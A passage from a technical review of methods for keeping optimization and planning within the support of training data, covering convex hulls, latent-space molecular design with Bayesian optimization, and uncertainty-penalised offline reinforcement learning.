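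Their case study sets avocado prices in eight regions of the United States. With no validity domain except a price limit of $2.00, the solver chose that price in seven regions, for a predicted weekly profit of $45.84 million. Average revenue in comparable weeks in the data was $31.10 million, before any costs. The predicted profit fell to $39.51 million with the box, $38.02 million with the hull, $34.37 million with the isolation forest and $32.54 million with the extended hull. The lower figures look more plausible, but the true profit at these prices is unknown.

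### A hull that moves with the search

All these methods fit one model to the whole dataset and solve one optimization problem. Öztekin and colleagues instead repeat both steps many times on the same fixed data. Their algorithm takes the data points nearest the current design and fits models of increasing complexity to them. It then tries larger neighbourhoods until the error on held-out points stops improving. The solver looks for the best design in the hull of the points used, and the algorithm continues from that design. A local model can be simpler than a global one because it describes only a small region.

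On the food-aid problem with 5,000 rations, ten rounds with decision trees led to the same ration as a single neural network fitted to all the data. The optimization problem that used the neural network had 5,091 variables, nearly all of them hull weights, while those that used decision trees had at most 1,242 each.

Another experiment shows that staying inside the hull guarantees little when data are sparse. Öztekin and colleagues generated 100 noisy measurements of a constraint with three inputs and ran the method for 30 rounds. Every returned design lay in the hull of the data used for its local model, but only six satisfied the true constraint. The constraint function must be at most 0, and its value for the worst design was 974. A search using one polynomial fitted to all the data returned a design with a value of about 32,000, but that search apparently had no hull constraint, so the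 comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of local models. The local-model method also tends to oscillate instead of settling on one design. Held-out error helps to choose among its designs, since the local predictions were fairly accurate in the rounds where that error was small.

### From ten dimensions to a hundred

The comparisons by Shi and colleagues stop at ten inputs, and part of their ranking should change with the number of dimensions. For Gaussian data, the hull of 700 training points lets a search move about 3.14 standard deviations from the mean in any fixed direction, regardless of the number of dimensions, while the distance allowed by the Mahalanobis limit grows as dimensions are added.

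| Dimensions | Hull of 700 points | Mahalanobis limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.14 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 3.08 |
| 5 | 3.14 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 3.14 | 4.28 |
| 100 | 3.14 | 11.15 |

The Mahalanobis constraint is stricter than the hull constraint up to four dimensions and looser from five onwards. In the first experiment, the stricter constraint usually gave the smaller average error. With two or four inputs, Mahalanobis distance did better in eight of 12 combinations of function and model, with one tie. With five or more, the hull did better in all nine. The pattern was weaker when the data had a hole. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the hull overall, but this ranking should not be expected to hold in high dimensions.

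The experiment with a hole in the data would also be uninformative in high dimensions. Shi and colleagues made the hole by removing points closer to the minimum than half the data's overall spread. If all coordinates vary equally, this removes about 22% of the points in two dimensions and 0.9% in ten. In the 100-dimensional test case, it would remove none of the 50,000 points, because the radius would be 5 and even the closest point is about 7 units from the minimum.

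A principal-component constraint may work better in high dimensions than it did in these tests. The constraint keeps a design close to the flat subspace in which the data vary most. Because their data had few dimensions, Shi and colleagues removed only the direction of least variation, which left the search free in all the others. Data with hundreds of correlated coordinates may have many directions with almost no variation, and the constraint would then exclude far more of the space.

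Zhu and Burer ran one test with 20 inputs, using neural networks and between 500 and 1,500 Gaussian points. Relative to the box, the median prediction error was 0.09 with the hull and 0.01 with the extended hull. They left out the isolation forest because a single run could take more than 30 minutes. The result is encouraging, but the function was a simple quadratic whose minimum was again at the centre of the data. With so few points in 20 dimensions, the hull contains the centre but few new draws from the same distribution, so the minimum lay in one of the few regions that the hull was sure to include.

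The food-aid experiment is stronger evidence because it has 25 foods and a known simulator, and its optimum wasn't placed at the centre. It shows that a hull can control prediction error with 25 foods, given more than 100,000 data points, but not how much cheaper a good ration outside the hull might have been.

In the 100-dimensional test case, that loss could be large, because an ordinary new design is at least 5.8 units outside the hull. An engineer could accept such designs by enlarging the hull by an ε of 5.8 or more, but this would extend it in every direction, including the one in which the surrogate's error grows fastest. The solver could then move at least 10 units in that direction, more than twice as far as any recorded design.

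## Keeping a latent-space search where the generative model has data

The constraints in the previous section apply to designs that are lists of numbers, such as the amounts of each food in a ration. A molecule is a structure of atoms and bonds, so a solver cannot average two molecules or change one by a tiny amount. Chemists can instead search a latent space, the space of codes from which a generative model produces its outputs. The search must stay where both the generative model and the property predictor had training data.

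### Searching over codes instead of molecules

Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*. They wrote molecules as SMILES strings, a text notation in which methane is "C", and trained a variational autoencoder on 250,000 drug-like molecules. The encoder turns a string into a code of 196 numbers. The decoder turns a code back into a string, sampling each character from probabilities it computes. A Gaussian process fitted to 2,000 molecules predicts a property from the code.

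A latent-space search tries to improve a molecule by encoding it, moving the code towards higher predictions and decoding the result. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues maximised a score that rewards drug-likeness and penalises molecules that are hard to make. Starting from molecules in the bottom tenth, their search consistently found better molecules than a random search or a genetic algorithm.

Later work mostly uses Bayesian optimization, which evaluates each decoded molecule, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate before choosing the next code. A wrong prediction then wastes one evaluation, whereas an engineer with a fixed dataset might never discover the error.

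### Invalid and absurd molecules

Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues warned that a latent space can contain large "dead areas", where codes decode to strings that describe no possible molecule. In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017) tested whether distance from the data was the cause. They added noise of about 1%, 10% or 50% to the codes of training molecules and decoded each code 500 times. The share of valid molecules fell as the noise grew and was lowest for codes chosen by Bayesian optimization. The decoder produced methane too often from codes far from the data, probably because "C" is the most common character in the training strings.

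Bayesian optimization tends to choose such codes because its usual selection rules favor uncertainty. Expected improvement, for example, is the average amount by which a new value would exceed the best one so far, counting shortfalls as zero. Suppose the best value is 2. A code near the data has a predicted value of 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a distant code has a predicted value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Both predictions are two standard deviations below the best value, but the expected improvement is 0.0004 for the near code and 0.0085 for the distant one, so the rule chooses the distant code even if it decodes to nothing.

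A decoder that produces only valid molecules does not keep the search where the model has data. In *Local Latent Space Bayesian Optimization over Structured Inputs*, Maus, Moore and colleagues (2022) used SELFIES, a notation in which nearly every string is a valid molecule. Their search reached an average of 545 on penalised logP, a common benchmark that subtracts penalties for large rings and difficulty of synthesis from the calculated logP.

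The training molecules of Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues have an average logP of 2.46. LogP is a base-10 logarithm, so a value of 500 would mean that a compound is 10^500 times as concentrated in oil as in water. For comparison, the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maus and colleagues say that the optimized molecules "clearly abandon any notion of reality" and take them as evidence that a strong optimizer can exploit the objective.

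### A thin shell in a large box

A variational autoencoder is trained with a prior, an assumed distribution of codes that is usually a standard Gaussian. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato used 56 latent dimensions, as do many later experiments. Draws from the prior then have a length of about √56, or 7.5, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so they lie near a shell as in the 100-dimensional test case, but with a smaller radius.

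Bayesian optimization usually searches a box. If each coordinate runs from −3 to 3, its square averages 3 over the box, so a uniform draw in 56 dimensions has a length of about √168, or 13. About 95% of prior draws are shorter than 8.6, but fewer than one in five million uniform draws are. In two dimensions, the region containing the shortest 95% of prior draws covers about half of the box.

Changing the size of the box does not help much:

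| Range of each coordinate | Typical length of a uniform draw | Share of prior draws inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| −1.73 to 1.73 | 7.5 | 0.8% |
| −3 to 3 | 13.0 | 86% |
| −5 to 5 | 21.6 | over 99.9% |

Codes in the smallest box typically have the right length, but the box excludes almost every code that the prior would produce. Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025) conclude in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* that no box can pick out the shell, even if the search keeps moving the box to the best code found so far.

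A convex hull would not identify the region where the model has data either, because it includes the midpoint of any two points inside it. The midpoint of two independent prior draws has a length of about 5.3, and fewer than one prior draw in a thousand is that short. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues therefore moved between molecules along an arc that kept the latent vector's length constant, instead of along a straight line.

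*Search at the Cost of Sampling* (2026) restricts the search to the sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of latent dimensions. It found a code on the sphere for 99.99% of 20,000 varied molecules, so the restriction excludes very little, though this doesn't show that every code on the sphere is good. The method reached lower logP scores than searches that leave the sphere, which the paper attributes to removing the exploit. The paper also applies the method to an image generator with 16,384 latent dimensions, where the sphere has a radius of 128.

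### Codes that the prior allows but the encoder does not use

The decoder learns from the codes that the encoder assigns to training molecules, and these need not follow the prior. The distribution of these codes, which researchers call the aggregate posterior, is the average q(z) of the encoder's distributions q(z|x) over the training molecules x. The penalty in the training objective splits exactly into two parts:

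average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

where p(z) is the prior and I(x; z) measures how much a code reveals about its molecule. Only the second part measures the mismatch between the encoder's codes and the prior. Training balances the whole penalty against accurate reconstruction, so some mismatch can remain.

Suppose the encoder places every coordinate near either 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. Every coordinate then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, and 56-dimensional codes have a length of about 7.5, all as expected under the prior. But only 19% of a prior draw's coordinates fall within 0.2 of 1 or −1, so practically no prior draw resembles a training code. A test of a code's length or prior density would not detect this difference.

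Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues found that each coordinate of their latent codes followed a normal distribution when examined separately, but that doesn't determine how the coordinates vary together. When they tried to decode 5,000 random codes up to 1,000 times each, only 73.9% of the codes ever produced a valid molecule.

Moss and colleagues report that one 128-dimensional encoder placed 95% of a sample of training molecules in a shell 0.06 thick. A shell containing 95% of draws from the 128-dimensional Gaussian prior would be about 2.8 thick, so the codes are much more uniform in length than the prior implies, although the paper presents them as an example of the Gaussian shell. Part of the difference may arise because an encoder's central codes lack the noise added in training.

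*Smoothing Dark Areas in Molecular Latent Diffusion* (2026) identifies codes outside the aggregate posterior as a source of invalid molecules. In its projection of codes for 2,000 small molecules, the invalid ones are concentrated in sparse outer regions. One remedy is to train a diffusion model on the codes, so that it generates codes like the encoder's instead of drawing them from the prior. According to the paper, this remedy also depends on how well the decoder tolerates small errors in the codes. In a test with perturbed codes, an autoencoder called TopVAE produced valid molecules 90.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% and 32.6% for two others.

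### Learning which codes decode well

Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a code decodes successfully, and multiplied the expected improvement by this probability. In the earlier example, suppose the near code has a 90% chance of decoding successfully and the distant one a 1% chance. The products are about 0.0004 and 0.00008, so the search now chooses the near code.

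A code counted as successful for the classifier if more than 20% of decoding attempts gave a valid molecule with a string of at least about five characters. With this constraint, over 80% of the codes the search chose decoded successfully, compared with under 5% without it. The constrained search found only slightly more distinct new molecules, but their quality was higher, with an average penalised logP at the 92nd percentile of the training data instead of the 36th.

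The classifier may have learned little about gaps between training codes. Its 117,440 negative examples were drawn uniformly from the latent space. If each coordinate ranged from −3 to 3 and the training codes followed the prior, a rule that accepts every code shorter than 10 would misclassify fewer than one in a thousand examples of either kind. The classifier could then do well using only a code's length, which doesn't show whether training codes are nearby.

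Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, avoid the need for negative examples by applying the ensemble view to the decoder. They create many versions of the decoder by randomly switching off some of its units, then measure how much the versions disagree about the output for a code z:

M(z) = H(average distribution) − average of H(each version's distribution),

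where H is entropy. If two versions are each certain of a different molecule, M is log 2. As with other ensemble scores, randomness that all the versions agree on does not count.

Computing M exactly would require summing over about 10^185 possible strings. Notin and colleagues instead estimate it from strings that the decoders produce, which are the ones with appreciable probability. The search rejects a code if M exceeds a threshold, such as the 99th percentile for training molecules.

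They compared this with using no constraint and with rejecting codes of low prior density. Each cell gives the share of valid decodings, followed by the best penalised logP.

| Search bound | No constraint | Prior density | Decoder uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22%; 4.0 | 30%; 4.2 | 33%; 4.5 |
| 10 | 1%; 3.9 | 3%; 2.9 | 11%; 6.6 |
| 15 | 1%; 10.3 | 1%; 3.9 | 5%; 27.6 |

Decoder uncertainty did best at every bound, but 95% of decodings still failed at the widest one. On a separate task with arithmetic expressions, it raised validity from 77% to 98%, while validity with the prior-density test was 76%. The prior-density result is consistent with a gap between the prior and the encoder's codes, because a code in such a gap can have a high prior density. Decoder uncertainty can also accept useful codes far from the prior. Among codes drawn with ten times the prior's spread, those with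 low uncertainty were much more likely to decode successfully.

### Moving the generative model towards good designs

Constraining the search to the region with data works only if that region contains good enough designs. Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2020) argue in *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* that it may not. Training fills the region that the prior covers with objects roughly in proportion to their frequency in the data. If most training objects score badly, so will most objects in the region, and there may be no room for anything much better than the best training object.

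One of their examples uses images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing a square of at most 400 pixels. The goal is to find the largest possible shape, which fills all 4,096 pixels. A model trained on these squares has no latent code that produces anything close to a full image, so even a perfect search fails.

Their solution is to retrain the model periodically on the original data and the newly evaluated designs, giving each a weight proportional to

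1/(kN + rank),

where N is the number of designs and the best one has rank 0. With N = 250,000 and k = 0.001, the best 1% receive about 35% of the total weight. If a search adds 50 designs better than all the others, they receive about 2.6% of the weight, compared with 0.02% under equal weighting. The model therefore devotes more of its latent space to designs like them.

With this method, Tripp and colleagues reached a penalised logP of 27.84 after 500 evaluations. The best earlier machine-learning result they knew of was 11.84, after about 5,000 evaluations. One specialised chemical method had reached 18.39 after 100 evaluations, which was higher than their method's score at that point.

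When the generative model is retrained on designs the search has found, a design that was initially outside the data can later lie in a well-covered region. This is sound if the designs' values are true measurements, because the new data then support predictions nearby. If the values come from a flawed formula, designs that the formula scores wrongly also come to count as within the data.

### Local regions that can travel

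Maus and colleagues use trust regions in the older sense, restricting the search to a box around the best code so far. The box doubles in size after several successes in a row and halves after several failures. A smaller box makes a high-dimensional search easier, but only helps if nearby codes have similar values. They therefore train the autoencoder and the surrogate together, which moves molecules with similar values closer together.

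This training helped on a more realistic task, finding molecules predicted to bind well to a dopamine receptor. After 1,000 evaluations, their method's average score was −13.8, where lower is better, compared with −12.9 for local search in a fixed latent space and −13.2 for a genetic algorithm that works directly on molecular graphs. After 5,000 evaluations, the genetic algorithm was ahead, at −16.5 against −15.4 for their method. *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate* (2026) also notes that such direct methods are highly competitive when many evaluations are possible.

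A local region limits the distance from the current best design, not from the original data. The region moves each time the search finds a better design, and many short steps can take the search far from the data. This is how a search that is always local could reach a penalised logP of 545, whereas the earlier latent-space searches of Tripp and colleagues and Notin and colleagues had reached about 28.

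### Sampling good codes instead of maximising a score

Moss and colleagues separate the surrogate from the generative model. Their Gaussian process predicts the property from the decoded molecule's chemical fragments and ignores the code. To choose a new molecule, they sample a code with probability proportional to

p(z) · P(the decoded molecule beats the best so far),

where p(z) is the prior density and the surrogate supplies the second factor.

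The probability of improvement can't exceed 1, so a high prediction can make up for an unlikely code only to a limited extent. In 56 dimensions, the prior density at length 13 is about 10^24 times lower than at length 7.5. For the longer code to be equally likely to be sampled, its probability of improvement would have to be 10^24 times higher, which is possible only if the shorter code's is at most about 10^-24.

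The sampling algorithm, preconditioned Crank–Nicolson, also keeps codes near the shell. In its standard form it proposes

z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · ξ,

where ξ is a fresh draw from the prior and β sets the size of the step. If z has a squared length of 56, so does z′ on average. An ordinary random step, z + βξ, would add 14 to the squared length on average when β = 0.5.

On a benchmark of 25 tasks with 300 search steps each, the method had the highest average score on 19, though often by less than one standard deviation. On logP it scored only 10.7, against 19.5 for the best competitor, as one would expect from a method that avoids strange molecules. In another experiment, methods that kept the autoencoder fixed did not match the new method's result after 100 steps, even when given up to 4,000. These comparisons change both the surrogate and the way of choosing codes, so they don't show how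 much each contributes. The surrogate becomes too slow for very large numbers of evaluations.

Guided diffusion is a related way to sample. A diffusion model generates an object by removing noise in many steps, and guidance adjusts each step in the direction that raises a predicted property h. Ideally, the results follow a density proportional to

p(z) · exp(w · h(z)),

where w is the strength of the guidance. Unlike a probability of improvement, the factor exp(w · h(z)) has no upper limit. If p is a standard Gaussian in 56 dimensions and h rises by 1 per unit along one direction, guidance shifts the whole distribution by w in that direction. The typical length is 7.7 for w = 2 but 9.0 for w = 5, beyond the 8.6 that holds 95% of prior draws. Guidance therefore acts as a penalty for leaving the data, and a steep enough prediction can overcome it.

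### Whether to constrain the code or the molecule

A constraint on the code is convenient because the search can apply it before decoding anything. But the surrogate predicts a score from the code, while the evaluation scores the decoded molecule. *Advancing Bayesian Optimization via Learning Correlated Latent Space* (2023) calls this an inherent gap in the method. One code can decode to several molecules. When Maus and colleagues decoded the same code 20 times with a widely used autoencoder, the molecules' scores had an average standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Encoding a molecule and then decoding it returned the original molecule only 76.7% of the time.

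Several methods try to close this gap. *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate* describes InvBO, which searches for a code that decodes to a given molecule, and NF-BO, which replaces the autoencoder with a normalizing flow that reconstructs its inputs exactly. Moss and colleagues use only the decoder's most likely output, so each code decodes to one molecule, and two codes for the same molecule get the same prediction.

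Distances between codes can also mislead, because the decoder may stretch some directions much more than others. *PepCompass* (2025), which designs short proteins, measures a small step δ by how much it changes the decoder's output. The squared distance is δᵀJᵀJδ, where J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives. If a step of 0.1 changes the output by 1 in one direction and by 0.01 in another, the first step counts as 100 times as long.

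*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) applies a similar standard to claims that a direction in latent space controls a property. Moving along the direction must meaningfully change the decoded molecules, not just raise the property value predicted from the latent code.

A search that checks only the decoded molecules may waste most of its effort on ones that fail. Notin and colleagues show this with an autoencoder that assembles molecules from chemical fragments and so produces only valid ones. They checked the ten best results with filters for molecules that are unstable, reactive or hard to make.

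| Constraint on the code | Best penalised logP | Share of top ten that pass | Best among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 1% | 1.2 |
| Prior density | 3.0 | 82% | 3.0 |
| Decoder uncertainty | 8.4 | 89% | 7.7 |

Filtering the results of the unconstrained search left almost nothing, but constraining the code first and then filtering gave the best usable molecule, which supports using both constraints. The prior-density test was too strict for molecules, although it had been too lenient for arithmetic expressions.

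### What a valid molecule says about the prediction

Even a molecule that is valid and has low decoder uncertainty may have a wrong predicted value, because both tests concern the generative model's training data, and the predictor usually learns from fewer molecules. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 250,000 molecules but fitted the Gaussian process that predicts properties to 2,000. Maus and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 1.27 million molecules and started with property values for 10,000. A code can therefore lie among thousands of the autoencoder's training codes and still be far from the code of every molecule with a known value.

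An engineer who cannot evaluate new molecules therefore needs a separate support test based on the labelled ones. Similarity to the nearest labelled molecule is a reasonable choice because it is related to error in the Merck datasets. The surrogate of Moss and colleagues includes a test of this kind, since its Gaussian process returns its default prediction and full variance for a new molecule that shares no fragments with any evaluated one.

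No such test can correct an error in the objective. The usual program for logP adds up a fitted contribution from each atom, so it can give a large enough molecule almost any value, much as the straight line in the first section keeps rising beyond its data. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato add that maximising logP is the wrong goal even when the calculation is right, because a drug's logP should fall within a moderate range. In the search that reached 545, the surrogate learned from the program's output, so more evaluations could bring its predictions closer to the program's values but could not correct the program's errors.

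## Single steps or whole trajectories in multi-step plans

The searches in the previous sections return a single design. A planner returns a sequence of actions, and it queries the learned model at every step, usually from a state that the model predicted. One test of a plan is per-step support, which requires the state and action at each step to resemble the data. A stricter test is trajectory support, which requires the whole sequence to resemble the data.

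### Counting plans and errors

Suppose a factory process has 20 stages with two possible settings each, and an engineer has records of 1,000 runs with random settings. Each setting appears in about 500 runs, so all 40 are well represented in the data. But there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible plans, and the records contain at most 1,000 of them. A test that accepts only recorded sequences therefore rejects over 99.9% of plans, probably including the best one.

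A trajectory test can accept plans that differ somewhat from the recorded runs. A random new plan typically differs from the nearest recorded run at three stages, and a test that allows three differences accepts about 72% of plans. But such a test counts a harmless change of setting the same as one that ruins the product.

A per-step support test accepts a plan of any length if every step passes, but the risk of error grows with the plan's length. If each accepted step has an independent 1% chance of a serious model error, the chance of at least one in a 100-step plan is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an error rate of about 0.05% per step. If errors are not independent, a 1% chance per step could give the whole plan anywhere from a 1% to a 100% chance of error.

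False alarms also accumulate over a run. If a test rejects 5% of familiar steps independently, only 0.6% of familiar 100-step runs pass at every step. One solution is to score each held-out run by its strangest step and set the threshold so that 95% of runs pass. Each step is still scored separately, but the false-alarm rate now applies to whole runs. The conformal guarantee then holds for new runs from the same source, but not for plans that an optimizer selects.

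### The case for single steps

A system is Markov if its next state depends only on the current state and action. The probability of a sequence of states is then a product of one-step probabilities:

p(s₁, …, s_T | s₀, a₀, …, a_{T−1}) = Π p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

A model that predicts every step of a plan correctly also predicts the whole sequence correctly, even if that sequence never occurred in the data. Rejecting a plan only because its steps never occurred together would lose the main benefit of having a model.

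Small errors can still grow, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most δ at every state it predicts, and one step of the true system multiplies the distance between two states by at most K. The gap between the predicted and true states after T steps is then at most

δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(T−1)).

After 100 steps, this is about 10δ for K = 0.9, 100δ for K = 1 and 138,000δ for K = 1.1. Keeping each step within the training data can keep δ small, but it doesn't change K.

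Feedback can prevent this growth. In model-predictive control, the planner plans several steps ahead, executes only the first action, measures the new state and plans again. Each measurement removes the accumulated gap. Knuth and colleagues' drone also had a controller that corrected each step.

### Stopping at the edge of the data or paying to leave it

Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded experience to find a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state. The aim is to maximise the total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. Two methods from 2020 apply per-step support here.

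*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's distribution over next states is guaranteed to be within total variation distance α of the true one. The model is then altered so that every unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, which the agent cannot leave and where every step earns a large negative reward. A policy trained in this altered model therefore learns to avoid unknown pairs.

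If rewards are at most R in size and the model has the right starting states, a policy's value in the altered model exceeds its true value by at most

2γRα/(1 − γ)².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, true values lie between −100 and 100. For α = 0.01, the bound is 198, almost the width of the whole range, so the guarantee is practically useless. For α = 0.001, the bound is 19.8. An error of 1% per step is too large for this guarantee, as it is for the 100-step plan above.

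Avoiding unknown pairs can also exclude the best policy. The resulting loss includes a term of 2R/(1 − γ) times the average of γ^T, where T is the time at which the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. In the same example, this term is 121 if T is always 50 but only 1.3 if T is always 500. Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which any method that uses only the data has a worst-case loss nearly as large.

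In practice nobody can guarantee α, so the method trains four networks and calls a pair unknown if any two disagree by more than a threshold. Planning without this safeguard worked well at first, but performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. With the safeguard, learning was stable, and the value in the altered model never substantially exceeded the true value.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a penalty instead of a halt. They replace the reward with

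r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where u is an upper limit on the model's error at that step. If u is valid and λ is large enough, a policy's total penalised reward in the model is a lower bound on its true return. The policy they find is also at least as good as any other policy, less 2λ times the total discounted u that the other policy would collect in the model.

The penalty lets a policy cross a short unfamiliar stretch if the reward beyond it is high enough, whereas HALT ends the plan at the first unknown step. Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on tasks that differ from those in the records. Their method used records of a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" running to teach it to jump while running. The method scored 4,017, compared with the 1,809 that the best recorded run would have scored. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, the method scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the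 best recorded run and 14 without the penalty.

For rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the theory sets λ to 99, so an error limit of 0.01 leads to a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest reward for one step. Yu and colleagues instead choose λ by hand, and for u they use the largest noise level that any network in an ensemble predicts. This estimates noise rather than disagreement between the networks, so it can miss unfamiliar inputs on which all the networks predict little noise. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and colleagues tried only this estimate and that later researchers compared others.

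The table gives the average scores that Kidambi and colleagues reported on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Robot | MOReL | MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 87.8 | 32.7 |
| Walker (two legs) | 65.1 | 28.8 |

MOPO did better on all four half-cheetah datasets, and MOReL did better on all eight hopper and walker datasets. This may be because a fall ends the run for the hopper and the walker but not for the half-cheetah, so a short risky stretch can reduce their total reward more. The methods also differ in how they measure uncertainty and train the policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether halting is better than a penalty.

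*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) criticises MOPO for often failing to match an expert even when the dataset includes expert behaviour. For example, in Yu and colleagues' own results on hopper data that were half expert, imitating the records scored 111.9, MOPO scored 23.7, and MOPO without the penalty scored 56.0.

Newer methods still use per-step tests. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends an imagined run when it enters an unreliable region and shows that this is equivalent to a MOReL-style halt with a reward of zero. This halt deters a policy only if continuing is worth more than zero. If every ordinary step has a reward of -1, a policy could gain by entering the unreliable region on purpose. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning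 Work* (2025) keeps MOPO's per-step penalty but trains the model to predict several steps from its own outputs, which targets accumulated error directly. The paper also applies the method to real robots.

### Errors in the value of the last state

A familiar step can also cause trouble because of how training assigns a value to the state it reaches. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model in MOPO-style training with the true simulator. This removed all model error, so the uncertainty penalties were all zero. Training failed in most environments, although performance should have improved if model errors had been the main problem.

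They trace the failure to the short imagined runs used in training. Each run starts at a recorded state and lasts k steps. A second network, Q, estimates the total future reward of an action, and training moves its estimate towards

r + γ·Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy would take there. Some states can appear only at the end of a run, so training uses their values as targets but never corrects them.

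Suppose runs last two steps, from A to B to D, and D can't be reached any sooner. If the network happens to assign D a value of 1,000, then with γ = 0.99 and no rewards, training moves B's value towards 990 and A's towards 980. The policy then learns to head for D. Sims and colleagues saw values grow so large that it would have taken rewards of about 10^8 to explain them, while the model's rewards stayed below 10.

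The value network is therefore a second surrogate with its own support, so a plan can stay within the dynamics model's data but end outside the value network's. Sims and colleagues respond by making the value estimates pessimistic. They apply their conclusion to all methods that penalise model uncertainty, but Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL's policies with a different algorithm, so it is less clear how much the problem affected their results.

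### Familiar steps that lead to a dead end

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that checking support at each step can fail even if the planner knows the true dynamics and the exact density of the data. In the paper's example, an agent starts at position 0 on a line and receives a reward equal to its movement, so moving right is rewarded.

Suppose a planner looks ten steps ahead. The records contain a step to the right from each position from 0 to 9 and a step to the left from each position from 0 to −9, each with probability 1/22. Staying put at −10 also has probability 1/22. The remaining 1/22 is divided equally among 1,000 actions at 10, so each has probability 1/22,000.

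If the planner requires a probability of at least 1/22 at every step, it accepts a plan of ten steps to the right and takes the first step. From position 1 onwards, the only recorded action is another step right, until position 10, where every action is unfamiliar. A planner that looked 11 steps ahead would avoid this trap, but Kang and colleagues show that a similar trap exists however far ahead a planner looks.

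Their solution is to score an action by the lowest density met along its best continuation:

G(s, a) = min over later actions of [max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t)],

where P is the density of the recorded states and actions. In the example, G is log 22, or 3.1, for the first step left, because the agent can walk to −10 and stay there. For the first step right, it is log 22,000, or 10.0. A threshold of 3.1 therefore allows only the step left.

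To calculate G, start with −log P(s, a) everywhere and repeatedly apply

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)},

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The first pass raises the score of a step right from position 9 to 10.0, because every action at position 10 scores at least that much. Each further pass carries the warning one position back, so it reaches the start after ten passes.

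If G is correct and an action's score is at most −log c, some continuation keeps the density at or above c forever. The planner can therefore avoid dead ends even if it looks only a few steps ahead. This guarantee assumes a deterministic system whose full state is visible, and it covers only familiarity, not reward. In the example, the familiar route to −10 earns −10 in total and the route to 10 earns +10, so the constraint rejects the more rewarding route. The constraint would be worth the lost reward only if an error at position 10 could be serious.

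In practice, Kang and colleagues learn the density with a normalizing flow and G with another network, using only recorded transitions. They discount the future during learning, which weakens the guarantee with each step. With a discount of 0.99 and no other error, a threshold of c = 0.01 guarantees a probability of only about 3 in a million after 100 steps.

They tested the constraint on a hopper, a lunar lander and a simulated patient whose blood glucose had to stay near a target. It gave better results on all three tasks than a density constraint, a constraint on ensemble disagreement or no constraint. The hopper fell over with a loose threshold, stood still with a strict one and reached its goal with a moderate one. The comparison used the best threshold for each method, which an engineer with only a fixed dataset can't find by trial. A second comparison reduces this concern by adding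 up performance over a range of thresholds.

The importance of the extra constraint depends on who or what produced the data. Kang and colleagues also studied a system that spirals outwards unless it is controlled. The agent could remain indefinitely in only a very small part of the densest region when the data came from random actions, but in most of that region when the data came from a controller that stabilised the system. With the controller's data, a per-step density test would accept few actions that lead to a dead end.

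### When history matters

The Markov argument fails if the recorded state leaves out something important. Suppose a drug damages the heart as the total dose builds up, but the records contain only the patient's current condition and current dose. If no patient received more than four doses, each step of a ten-dose plan can still resemble steps in the training data. The model's prediction for another dose averages over patients who had received at most three before it, so it would not reflect the damage from the tenth.

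The best remedy is to add the total dose to the state, so that the test can flag the tenth dose as unfamiliar. If nobody knows which variable is missing, the test can instead require short sequences of steps to be familiar. In the factory example, any five consecutive stages have 32 possible sequences of settings, and each appears in about 31 of the 1,000 runs. Ten stages have 1,024 possible sequences, with about one run each. Longer sequences capture more of the history, but the number of runs per sequence falls quickly.

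Kang and colleagues extend their method to systems with hidden state. The guarantee then has an additional error term, which depends on how much the observation can vary for the same underlying state.

### Models of whole trajectories

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, train a diffusion model called Diffuser on recorded trajectories. It treats a plan as a table with one column per time step, listing the state and action. It starts with random numbers and removes noise from the whole table at once, so later steps can influence earlier ones. Plans should follow a density proportional to

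p(τ)·h(τ),

where τ is the plan, p(τ) its density under the model and h(τ) a factor that favours plans with high reward or the right destination. For rewards, h is the exponential of the total reward. As with guided diffusion in a latent space, a high enough predicted reward can therefore outweigh a low density.

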